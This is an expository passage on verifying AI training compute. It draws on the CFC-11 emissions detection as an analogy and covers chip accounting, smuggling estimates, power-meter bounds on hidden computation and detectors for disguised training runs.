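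The formula does not work on a single case. Zwieback and colleagues write the buoy's error variance as the average of (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₃), which is equivalent to the half-sum formula. For one set of three readings, the middle reading is above one of the others and below the other, so its product is negative. The estimates for Apertus are 6.74 × 10^24 from parameters, 8.6 × 10^24 from recorded hardware use and 1.3 × 10^25 from energy, so the calculation gives the hardware estimate a negative error variance. Whichever figure was in the middle would get a negative result, so the result doesn't measure the quality of the hardware estimate.

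Pooling runs would reduce the uncertainty only slowly. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes further training of both original Apertus models, which brings the family to four large runs. Erben and colleagues compared two estimates for each of 23 models, and even adding a third estimate for each would leave an uncertainty of about 47%. The method also assumes that the errors stay the same size from case to case, and there is little reason to expect that when a developer changes its chips, number format and training methods with each new model.

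An observer could instead divide one run into many short periods. For a 90-day run, the operator could record the tokens processed, the chips' activity and the metered energy in each of the 2,160 hours. Conditions change little from one hour to the next, so these are far fewer than 2,160 independent cases. A false parameter count would also distort every hour by the same factor, which is a constant offset on a logarithmic scale and has no effect on the variance of the differences. An observer could use hourly records to detect that an operator had switched off a meter for a week or moved chips to another job, but detecting a constant understatement would require comparing at least one of the measurements with something outside the operator's records.

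## Finding what nobody declared: banned CFC-11 and unlocated AI chips

Comparing estimates of a declared training run cannot reveal an undeclared one. Atmospheric scientists have solved a similar problem at least once, by showing that the air contained more CFC-11 than the reported figures could explain. Manufacturers used this gas mainly in insulating foam and cooling equipment, and it destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010, and they had reported almost no production since 2006. In 2018, air samples showed that somebody was probably still making it.

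### A gas that disappeared too slowly

CFC-11 enters the air from leaking foam and equipment, and from any new production. Sunlight in the stratosphere then destroys about 2% of it a year. The balance, with every term per year, is

change in stock = emissions − stock / lifetime

The lifetime of CFC-11, the average time a molecule stays in the air, is between 43 and 67 years. An observer who combines this lifetime with measurements of how much CFC-11 is in the air and how fast that amount is changing can calculate emissions without asking any producer.

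In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) detected the increase using air from 12 remote sites. Staff fill a pair of flasks about once a week, when the wind blows from a clean direction, and a laboratory in Colorado analyses the air. The CFC-11 concentration fell by 2.1 ± 0.3 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 ± 0.2 parts per trillion a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

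One part per trillion of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,000 tonnes. In the first period the concentration averaged about 247 parts per trillion, or 5.9 million tonnes in total. CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years, so about 103,000 tonnes broke down each year. But the total fell by only 50,000 tonnes a year, so emissions must have replaced the other 53,000.

By 2016 the atmosphere held about 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and about 96,000 tonnes broke down each year. If emissions had stayed at 53,000 tonnes a year, the concentration would have fallen by 1.8 parts per trillion a year. It fell by only 1.0, or 24,000 tonnes, which implies emissions of about 72,000 tonnes a year.

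Montzka and colleagues used a more detailed model, with separate compartments for the two hemispheres and the stratosphere, and averaged over 2014 to 2016. They found a smaller rise, from 54,000 ± 3,000 to 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes (25 ± 13%).

An error in the lifetime mostly cancels out of the estimated increase in emissions, because it affects both periods in the same way. In the simple calculation, a lifetime of 52 years raises both emissions figures by more than 10,000 tonnes but changes the increase by less than 1,000 tonnes.

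A *change* in the lifetime would not cancel. If emissions had stayed at 53,000 tonnes, slower destruction could have explained the slower decline, but the lifetime would have had to rise from 57.5 to about 72 years. To test this kind of explanation, Montzka and colleagues compared the hemispheres. Most CFC-11 comes from the north and takes about a year to mix into the south, so new emissions should widen the gap in concentration between them. The gap had grown by 50%, but it did not grow in simulations with real winds and constant emissions. However, the simulations showed that unusual air circulation had contributed to the slower decline, and that the increase in emissions might be as little as half the first estimate.

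The team concluded that unreported production was the most likely source of the higher emissions. Old foam was another possible source, since products around the world still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008. But to explain the measurements without new production, the share escaping each year would have had to double in about 15 years. If demolished buildings were responsible, emissions should have risen first in the developed countries that had used most of the gas in the 1970s, yet American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014.

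### From a global total to eastern China

The global balance showed only that the source was in the northern hemisphere. The first clue that it was in eastern Asia came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which receives air from that region in autumn. At the observatory, concentrations of two other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009. After 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them. But Hawaii was too far away for scientists to map the source or measure its size.

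Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan were close enough to record a spike in CFC-11 when a plume of polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012. In a 2019 study, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced the plumes back. They used weather data to simulate how pollution would travel to the stations, then worked out which emissions would reproduce the measured concentrations, as members of the team explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

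Eastern China accounted for 40 to 60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia showed no sign of a regional increase. No station was close enough to detect one in most of South America, Africa, India or western China. Scientists have never located the source of the rest, which might have come from any of these places, or from eastern China if the estimate was too low.

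Emissions began to rise in 2013. Detecting the rise took about five years, until the global result appeared in May 2018, and finding the main source took six, until the regional result appeared in May 2019. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because changes in the winds can distort estimates of global emissions for three to five years at a time.

China's environment ministry disputed the regional finding but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* Inspections had already begun in late 2018. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, found that global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in one year, to 52,000 ± 10,000 tonnes in 2019, close to the level before the rise. A second network, using different sites and instruments, recorded the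 same faster decline in atmospheric concentration. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres also narrowed, and the correlation between CFC-11 and the other gases at Mauna Loa disappeared.

The companion study, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021), estimated eastern China's emissions at 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, lower than before 2013. The region accounted for 60 ± 30% of the global fall in emissions. Emissions probably fell elsewhere too, but the locations are unknown.

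The amount of undeclared *production* is much less certain, because most of the new gas probably went into foam and has yet to escape. Montzka and colleagues estimate that emissions in 2014–2018 were 17,000 to 37,000 tonnes a year above what old foam and equipment would have released. The production needed to cause this could have been 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. Inspectors in China found far less production than either range, so the air samples were better evidence of its scale than the inspections.

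### The same balance for AI chips

An observer looking for undeclared training runs could set up a similar balance for chips:

unlocated chips = chips produced − chips retired − chips located

Production is the easiest term to estimate because few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Retirement is harder to estimate because, unlike CFC-11, which breaks down at a rate chemists can calculate, a chip is scrapped when its owner decides, and the owner could report it as scrapped while still using it.

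The best public source on located chips is Epoch AI's database of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. That leaves 54% unlocated, though the share could plausibly be from 21 to 70%.

The total was about 20 million H100-equivalents in April 2026 and has grown since. Using April's total, 54% is nearly 11 million. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, roughly a thousandth of that 11 million, could reach the European threshold in about a month.

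Most of these chips are not hidden. The database concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mainly in the United States, and Epoch AI has not yet studied the rest. It can easily miss sites below 100 MW, which attract less news coverage. Sites that the database treats as small can still matter, since the hypothetical 100 MW site described earlier could cross the European threshold within days. Buildings without visible cooling equipment, such as Amazon's standard design, are a second gap.

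Chips at a known site count as located even when it is unclear who owns or uses them. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, "possibly owned and used by ByteDance".

Many AI chips have a known owner but no known location, so a regulator at least knows whom to ask about them. *How to Catch a GPU* cites earlier Epoch AI figures in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips had a known owner but only 15% were in an identified facility. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners.

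The unlocated share is calculated from the difference between two large estimates, so modest errors have a large effect. If the estimates for known sites were 20% too high on average, the database would cover 38% of capacity, and the unlocated share would be 62% instead of 54%. On April's total, that difference is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

Bookkeeping errors can be almost as large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that its ownership data had double-counted some of the cloud company Oracle's chips, inflating the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. An observer who relied on that total would have searched for chips that did not exist. Epoch AI found the error by comparing its own records.

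### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

China is a harder test of the method, because many of its chips come from domestic companies or through illegal channels. The Chinese company Huawei designs its own Ascend AI chips but has relied partly on silicon from abroad. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Huawei obtained about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, from TSMC through a Chinese proxy company, despite American export restrictions. These dies could provide as much computing power as about 1 million H100s. Because Huawei used a proxy, TSMC's records could have listed the right number of dies but the wrong customer.

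Some Ascend chips ended up at Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined satellite images of its three zones, which contain nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling equipment and, according to the cooling model, a combined IT power of 286 MW. Moving fans and other signs suggest that three of the four are operating.

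Cooling equipment shows only how much a building could hold, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reduces the figure using a reported rack occupancy of about 76%. This brings the four buildings down to 216 MW and the three in operation to 170 MW. But the 76% applies to the whole Horinger New Area, a larger district. If the racks in Huawei's AI buildings were full, capacity would be about a third higher than the estimate.

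Cottier and Bye inferred the number of chips from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. At 40% utilisation, a site at the low end of that interval would take about eight days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and one at the high end about two.

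They then checked whether Huawei had sold enough chips to fill the site. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and Horinger would account for about 11% of the supply. This check could have exposed an impossible result, such as a site with more chips than Huawei had ever made. It is weaker evidence that the result is right, because they also used the sales estimates to decide which chips to assume were there.

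Horinger was never secret. Construction began after an official ceremony in October 2023, and the local government announced progress on individual buildings. The study shows that outsiders can estimate the capacity of a large Chinese site without the owner's help, but not that they could find a site that its owner was trying to hide.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers hide their chips, at least from the American authorities. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimate combines two calculations, since nearly every smuggled chip must both leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China.

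| Calculation | Method | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Known cases, scaled up for undetected ones | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | Number of sellers in China × chips per seller, scaled up for deals outside the market | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | Weighted average of the two | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The known cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up most of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and resembles the chip balance on a small scale. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of about 50,000 is suspicious, but it does not prove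 that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI allows that none may have.

The diversion estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators have detected. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10 to 80%. If every allegation were true, 300,000 known chips would imply a total of 375,000 at 80% detection and 3 million at 10%. More detail about the known cases would not show which total is closer.

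The two medians are close, but each interval spans roughly a factor of ten, so the estimates could hardly have disagreed. They also share some evidence, because the same chips can appear in both a report about diversion and one about resale. The combined interval is narrower than either original, which is justified only to the extent that the two estimates' errors are independent.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The two governments collected these figures for their own purposes, and the $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling. But countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and the category includes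 servers without AI chips.

Smuggling moves chips between countries without changing how many exist, so even a perfect count of production would not reveal it. Investigators discover it by comparing records from both ends of a shipment or by visiting the places where the chips should be.

### No common atmosphere for computation

Scientists could detect undeclared CFC-11 because it accumulates and spreads everywhere. Gas released in Shandong reaches Hawaii within weeks and the South Pole within a year or two, and most of it stays in the air for decades. A dozen remote sites were therefore enough to measure the world total. Computation produces heat and uses electricity, but both effects are local and neither is specific to AI, so an instrument in Antarctica could not measure how much computation the world performs in a year.

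The chip balance lacks the independent measurement that made the gas balance informative. Montzka and colleagues compared producers' reports with measurements of the air, whereas an observer of chips compares sales records with lists of known data centres. If a manufacturer left a batch out of its records, the batch would be missing from the total too. The nearest substitute is to count production at several stages. For instance, memory makers could report how much high-bandwidth memory they had supplied for AI chips. A chip maker that concealed some of its output would then appear to have bought too much memory, unless the memory makers helped conceal it.

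The ban also made CFC-11 measurements easier to interpret. Reported production was close to zero and the amount in the atmosphere was changing by about 1% a year, so a few thousand tonnes of new emissions stood out. Owning AI chips, however, is legal in most circumstances, and the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. An extra 10,000 chips are undetectable in that total. An unlocated chip would be evidence of a violation only if a law or treaty required owners to register every chip.

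Chips are in one respect easier to track than a gas, because a manufacturer can number each one and an inspector can check that a particular chip is where its owner says it is. With a complete register, an observer could in principle account for every chip, which would be impossible for every molecule of CFC-11.

But even a complete register would show only where computation could take place. An operator could carry out an undeclared run on registered chips, and nothing would build up that could be measured later. The five years it took to detect the CFC-11 emissions were tolerable because the emissions continued and the gas remained in the air. A training run may last only three months, after which the chips are used for other work.

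Construction gives observers more time. At Horinger, about 20 months passed between land clearing and the first signs that a building was operating, so a satellite could reveal a new site well before anyone trained a model there. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. A facility would also need to be about that size to reach the European threshold in a month. An operator willing to wait ten months could use 1,000 chips in a building that draws about 1 MW, and one that rented space in an existing data centre would not have to build anything.

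## Measuring an operator that can shape the signal

A finished training run leaves nothing in the air to sample, so an observer who has located the chips has to measure them while they work. A power meter is an obvious instrument because every operation uses energy. But unlike air, which does not react to measurement, an operator can find out what the observer measures and change what its machines run, and therefore what they emit.

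### The ambiguity set

The *ambiguity set* of a reading is the range of workloads that would produce it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calls it the "identified set". Suppose a meter shows that a chip used 1,000 joules on arithmetic. If each operation took 2 picojoules (1 pJ = 10^−12 joules), the chip performed 5 × 10^14 operations. If each took 1 pJ, it performed 10^15. Both workloads belong to the ambiguity set, and a more accurate meter would not distinguish them.

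A lidar echo also has an ambiguity set, and an analyst with a simple lidar narrows it by assuming a typical lidar ratio. This works reasonably well on average, because nothing makes the dust above a lidar systematically unlike other dust. But an operator that wants to understate its computation has a reason to run an unusual workload, so the observer can't rely on typical values and has to consider the largest amount of computation in the ambiguity set. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because the operator can make the same choice every time.

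### From power to operations

Kimpson and colleagues start from a simple model of a chip's power:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the power that does not go into arithmetic, such as the chip's idle draw and the cooling. Over a whole observation period, the equation becomes

energy = average energy per operation × number of operations + overhead energy

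The meter measures the total on the left. The observer wants the number of operations, but the energy per operation and the overhead are also unknown, and the operator influences both.

Energy per operation varies because a chip's transistors use energy mainly when they switch. More precise number formats involve more circuitry, and multiplying two long, varied numbers switches far more transistors than multiplying by zero. A faster clock speed generally requires a higher voltage, and the energy of each switch rises with the square of the voltage. Fetching data from more distant memory also takes more energy.

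To measure these effects, Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications, the main arithmetic of AI, on an Nvidia A100. They tried every combination of five number formats, six kinds of data and two memory arrangements. The format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5 and the data by a factor of 1.88. The memory arrangement changed it by only 4%, although they expect a larger effect in programs that move more data per operation. They could not control the clock on the system they used, so they estimated its effect from the physics as a factor of about 1.5. Across the combinations they tested, energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ, a factor of about 25.

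These figures refer to the operations the chip executes, including any recalculation, rather than those the model's mathematics requires.

### How much hidden computation a reading allows

Kimpson and colleagues summarise the ambiguity in a single number, β:

β = largest hidden computation that fits the reading / machine's capacity in the declared number format

Capacity here means the number of operations the machine could perform at its peak rate over the same period. If β is 0.5, the observer cannot rule out hidden work equal to half that capacity. β can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. For example, an A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers but 624 trillion with 8-bit integers.

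The calculation assumes that the observer can trust the meter and that the declared work really ran. Hidden work can only add energy, so only an unexpectedly high reading is suspicious. But the observer does not know exactly how much energy the declared work needed, and has to accept any total that an honest operator could have reached. The difference between the lowest and highest honest totals is energy that might have gone into something else:

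hidden operations ≤ (spread in energy per declared operation × declared operations + spread in overhead energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation

Hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. The lower of the two limits determines β.

If the observer has checked that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, its energy on the A100 is between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation, a spread of 1.09 pJ. The A100's idle power ranged from 62.9 watts when cold to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. A 5% allowance for meter error at each end widens the spread in overhead to 41.2 watts. To find the lowest energy of a hidden operation, Kimpson and colleagues added known amounts of extra work to a fixed 10-second period and measured how much the total energy rose. For 8-bit integers, the lower confidence limit was 0.51 pJ per operation.

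If the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's 16-bit capacity, it performs about 131 trillion operations per second. The 1.09 pJ spread then amounts to 143 watts, and the overhead brings the total that the observer cannot account for to 184 watts. At 0.51 pJ each, that is enough for 361 trillion hidden operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. This is the highest possible β, because less declared work would reduce the uncertainty about energy and more would leave the chip less time for hidden operations.

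The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound, calculated with the least favourable value of every unknown at once, and perhaps no real workload could combine them all. The team compared pairs of runs on another A100 to find out how much ambiguity a real chip can produce. Both runs in a pair performed the same declared work and used nearly the same energy, but one also performed undeclared work. The largest undeclared workload that passed the energy test was 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true maximum for an observer with a meter and a checked number format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

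Even the lower figure is too high for verifying a declaration, because an ordinary training run at 40% utilisation would perform about as much computation on the same chip in the same time.

### Re-running the declared work

An observer can reduce the ambiguity by *re-running* the declared work, executing the same program on the same data using hardware the observer controls. This replaces a wide range for the energy per declared operation with a measured value, as ATLID's second measurement does for the lidar ratio.

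Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| Condition added | Highest β |
|---|---|
| The meter is trustworthy, the declared work really ran, and the observer has checked its number format | 1.16 |
| The observer knows the chip's clock setting and where in memory the data were | Not calculated |
| The observer re-runs the declared work, and the energy per operation on the two machines agrees to within 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
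| Any hidden work needs at least as much energy per operation as the cheaper of two language-model workloads that the team measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was loaded and working throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The clock condition is the hardest to meet. Kimpson and colleagues know of no current way for an observer to establish the clock setting without trusting the operator. If the setting is unknown, the observer may re-run the work at a different voltage from the operator's, and β stays close to 1. The figure of 0.34 is therefore what re-running could achieve with an instrument that does not yet exist in usable form.

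The agreement to within 0.05 pJ is also an assumption. The team repeated its measurements on three more A100s and found differences of 2 to 3%, which would support the assumption for chips of the same model. They did not test whether a measurement on one model applies to another. If the gap were 0.2 pJ, β would be about 0.54.

The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from restricting what the hidden work could be. The operations that used the least energy in the earlier experiments multiplied zeros, which achieves nothing useful. The team therefore measured two workloads based on a layer of a real language model, using 8-bit integers for most of the arithmetic and real text as input. These needed at least 2.53 pJ per operation, about five times as much as the zeros. That is a sensible guide to how much energy useful AI work needs, but two workloads cannot establish a minimum for all such work, and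 Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that they do.

They also considered an observer who knows only that any hidden work used 16-bit numbers. This knowledge lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66 with a checked format and from 0.34 to 0.23 with re-running. They think the 16-bit assumption is reasonable for frontier training, because training a leading model in 8-bit integers is not practical. The assumption is less safe on newer chips that support 8-bit floating-point training.

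### The understated run

β can show whether a power meter would expose the company that performs 3 × 10^25 operations but declares 9 × 10^24. At 40% utilisation, its chips could have performed 7.5 × 10^25 operations at peak over the same period. The declared work takes up 12% of that capacity and the undeclared work 28%. If the whole cluster behaved like the A100 in the experiments, the highest β values in the table would be too pessimistic, because they assume more declared work than 12%.

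With a meter and a checked format, the formula gives a β of 0.52 for this case. An undeclared 28% is well below that, so the observer could not detect the false declaration from the energy reading. With re-running and a known clock, β falls to 0.27, only just below the 28% the observer needs to detect. With every condition in the table, it falls to 0.04, and the false declaration would be obvious.

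A small β can still allow a large hidden run, because β is a share of capacity, while legal thresholds are fixed numbers of operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform about 7.8 × 10^26 operations at peak in 90 days. If a β of 0.059 applied to it, the observer could not rule out 4.6 × 10^25 hidden operations, more than four times the European threshold.

Nobody has shown that the figures apply to such a cluster. They come from one model of chip, the A100, on one computing system. The team read the energy from a counter on the chip, whereas a real observer would use an external meter. That meter would have its own calibration error and would also record power conversion losses and cooling, both of which would widen the uncertainty in the overhead. In a data centre, the operator also decides how to divide the declared work among thousands of chips, and Kimpson and colleagues have not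 worked out a bound for that case. Someone could reuse the formula for other hardware but would have to measure the inputs again.

### Telling training from other work

If an operator has declared that its chips do no training, an observer may only need to establish what kind of work the chips are doing, not count their operations. Several groups published experiments on identifying the kind of work in 2026, with much better results than energy measurements gave for the amount of computation.

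In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power and temperature, once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, covering training, inference (the use of trained models) and work unrelated to AI. For 49 workloads on a desktop computer, they also compared the reported power with readings from a smart plug. A program trained on part of the data was 98.2% accurate at identifying whether a chip was being used for training. It was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised workloads from chip models it had not seen.

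The 98.2% applies only when the operator acts in good faith and passes on genuine readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that a real monitoring system would need security features in the chip to stop the operator forging readings. Even genuine readings can be harder to classify if the operator disguises the training. In their tests, the program recognised between 43% and 87% of disguised training that was designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the program and was of a kind new to the current one.

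An observer who owns the sensor doesn't have to rely on the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. The probe measured the current's magnetic field about 10 million times per second. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and work unrelated to AI with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not encountered. Training was most recognisable when the chip updated the model's parameters, because the current then dropped and fluctuated more slowly. Nearly all the useful information was at low frequencies, so the program still reached about 95% accuracy at 38,000 samples per second. A much cheaper instrument might therefore be enough.

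Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four kinds of disguised training. Even without earlier examples of a disguise, a program detected three of the four kinds at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth kind 48 to 88% of the time, and an additional rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69% in the models they timed.

The experiment covered one chip, and the inference recordings included reading a prompt but not generating an answer. A program can perform well on such recordings and still fail on others. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's program to new recordings from the same model of chip. One version misclassified all the prompt reading as training, while the other did so in only 2.4% of the recordings. Like a satellite retrieval, the program needs validation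 wherever someone intends to use it.

Kimpson's own method does not need examples of training. The observer records the operator's declared, permitted work, and a program learns what that work looks like, then flags anything sufficiently different. In tests on one H200 running a small language model, it flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods containing hidden training. It also detected all 188 training episodes hidden among inference on the test day, usually within about three seconds.

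An alarm from this method means that the work is undeclared, but not necessarily that it is training. An undeclared scientific calculation, for example, sets it off almost continuously. This is an advantage for a treaty that requires operators to declare everything, since any undeclared work deserves an explanation. But the observer would need recordings of every permitted workload, and a company serving many models to millions of users might have many such workloads.

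In a data centre, the signal of a large training run is a rhythmic rise and fall in power use, which occurs because the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results roughly once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even when its pace drifts. The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings per second and averages each over no more than half a second, so ordinary hourly or monthly electricity records would be useless.

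These results all come from simulated power data. The model of training uses published measurements, but the team had to devise its own model of inference and has not compared it with a real data centre. The program still detected 87% of runs within a day against the most effective disguise the team tried. That disguise required about 93% more computation to reach the same result in a small training experiment.

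All these methods are more useful for finding an undeclared run than for correcting an understated one. If a company has declared a training run, detecting it gives the observer no new information. Runs of 9 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations could have the same rhythm. To tell them apart, the observer would need to know how long the run lasted and how much computation each cycle contained.

### False alarms

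In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) noted that no published study had given a false-positive rate, the share of innocent work that a detector wrongly flags, for power-based detection of training. Ansari argued that regulators need this rate before they base decisions on power readings. The studies published later that year provide some first figures.

Rahman and Tajdari report a false-positive rate of 3.06%, even though their program uses other readings as well as power. At a site with 10,000 chips and no training, that rate would put about 300 chips under suspicion at any time. The errors would probably cluster in particular kinds of work, so an observer might learn to recognise them. An observer can also require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more training.

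Kimpson found lower rates with the current probe, at 0.6% of five-second periods while the chip generated text and 0.1% while it was idle. The monitor raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work because it required several suspicious periods close together. However, the chip was idle for all but about 29 minutes of that time. No alarms occurred in those 29 minutes, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about six an hour. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours on each of 10,000 chips would come to about 27,000 a day, too many for inspectors to investigate individually.

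In the simulated data centre, Kimpson and colleagues set the detector to give a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods, or about three a day. Combining the evidence from a whole day reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. A real site could have more false alarms, because other regular loads can produce a similar rhythm. The power-management system of a single A100, for example, caused a regular fluctuation of its own. The team suggests listing such sources for each site, as astronomers do for gravitational-wave detectors.

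### What observers can add

The clock setting would be the most valuable measurement to add to a power meter. A circuit that switches at a given frequency also radiates at that frequency, so Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect the clock frequency. The observer could then look up the corresponding voltage for that model of chip. Nobody has yet demonstrated this for verification. Gargiulo and Kulp used their probe to classify work, not to read the clock.

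A separate, trustworthy measurement of the overhead would also help. Overhead accounts for about 70% of the remaining ambiguity under the strictest conditions in the table, and measuring it directly would reduce β from 0.059 to 0.030. The observer could also use the timing of the power readings as well as their total, because a real chip cannot change its speed and power arbitrarily from one moment to the next. Network taps, which record the data passing between chips, could supply evidence that does not depend on energy.

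Some data centres install equipment that evens out their demand to protect the electricity grid. This can remove the training rhythm from the supply, so the observer would need a meter on the chips' side of that equipment. A probe on an individual chip's cable requires even closer access, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect it would probably also require continuous monitoring on site.

A monitor that compares current work with earlier recordings also depends on how the observer made those recordings. Kimpson found that recordings from a few minutes of one day caused the monitor to flag 29% of the same work on other days, so the observer should record over several sessions. Inspectors should be present during the recordings, because undeclared work in them can stop the monitor from raising an alarm later. Inspectors can test the monitor by occasionally running known training on the monitored chip.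 The test has to resemble the hardest cases, since a monitor that recognises obvious training may still miss training mixed with other work. This resembles checking a radiosonde against a reference thermometer before launch, except that the reference has to cover cases an operator might deliberately choose.

*How to Catch a GPU* describes a simpler fallback for chips whose work nobody can verify, in which the operator switches them off and inspectors continuously check that they stay off. A power meter is well suited to this because a disconnected chip should draw no power. The observer does not have to know how much energy an operation uses.

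## Who runs the instruments and who may see the data

A meter showing that no power reaches a disconnected chip is good evidence only if the chip's operator cannot tamper with the meter. When atmospheric scientists compare instruments, independence mostly means that the instruments' errors are unrelated. Monitoring AI chips also requires *independence of ownership*, meaning that the people who run the instruments do not answer to the party they observe.

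Instruments can have independent operators without having independent errors, or the reverse. Weather services in many countries fly radiosondes made by the same company. The services do not answer to one another, but sunlight heats all their sensors in the same way, so their errors are related. An AI company might own both the power meter in its data centre and the software that counts training tokens. Their errors are unrelated, so comparing them could reveal an honest mistake in either, but not a deliberate change to both.

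### How weather services share data

National weather services own and staff most radiosonde stations, and they have not always shared the readings. During the Second World War, governments treated weather reports as military secrets. In the 1990s the obstacle was commercial, because some European services sold the kind of data that the American service gave away. In 1995 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reached a compromise that required members to exchange "essential" data freely but let them put conditions on the commercial use of "additional" data.

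The WMO's 2021 data policy has a similar division. Members "shall" exchange core data without charge or restriction and "should" exchange a wider set of recommended data. The rules for the Global Basic Observing Network, the minimum set of stations that members must run, use the same two verbs. Fujiwara and colleagues explain that "shall" marks an obligation and "should" a strong encouragement. Members must make the twice-daily soundings to 30 hectopascals, and they should also send balloons to 10 hectopascals, about 32 km, at least once a day from stations no more than 1,000 km apart.

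The WMO cannot fine a country that launches too few weather balloons. But countries have a strong reason to exchange readings, since next week's weather over Europe depends partly on today's weather over North America. AI companies would like to see each other's records but do not need them to train their own models, so a similar exchange is unlikely to develop without a law.

Space agencies own most of the large research satellites, and scientists at ground stations check the satellites' measurements. According to ACTRIS, a European network of atmospheric research stations, more than 40 of its sites timed observations of clouds and particles to the EarthCARE satellite's passes during its first year. The European Space Agency, which owns the satellite, organised the programme and invited the scientists who did the checking. Those scientists still published the faults they found, including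 the unreliable lidar ratios.

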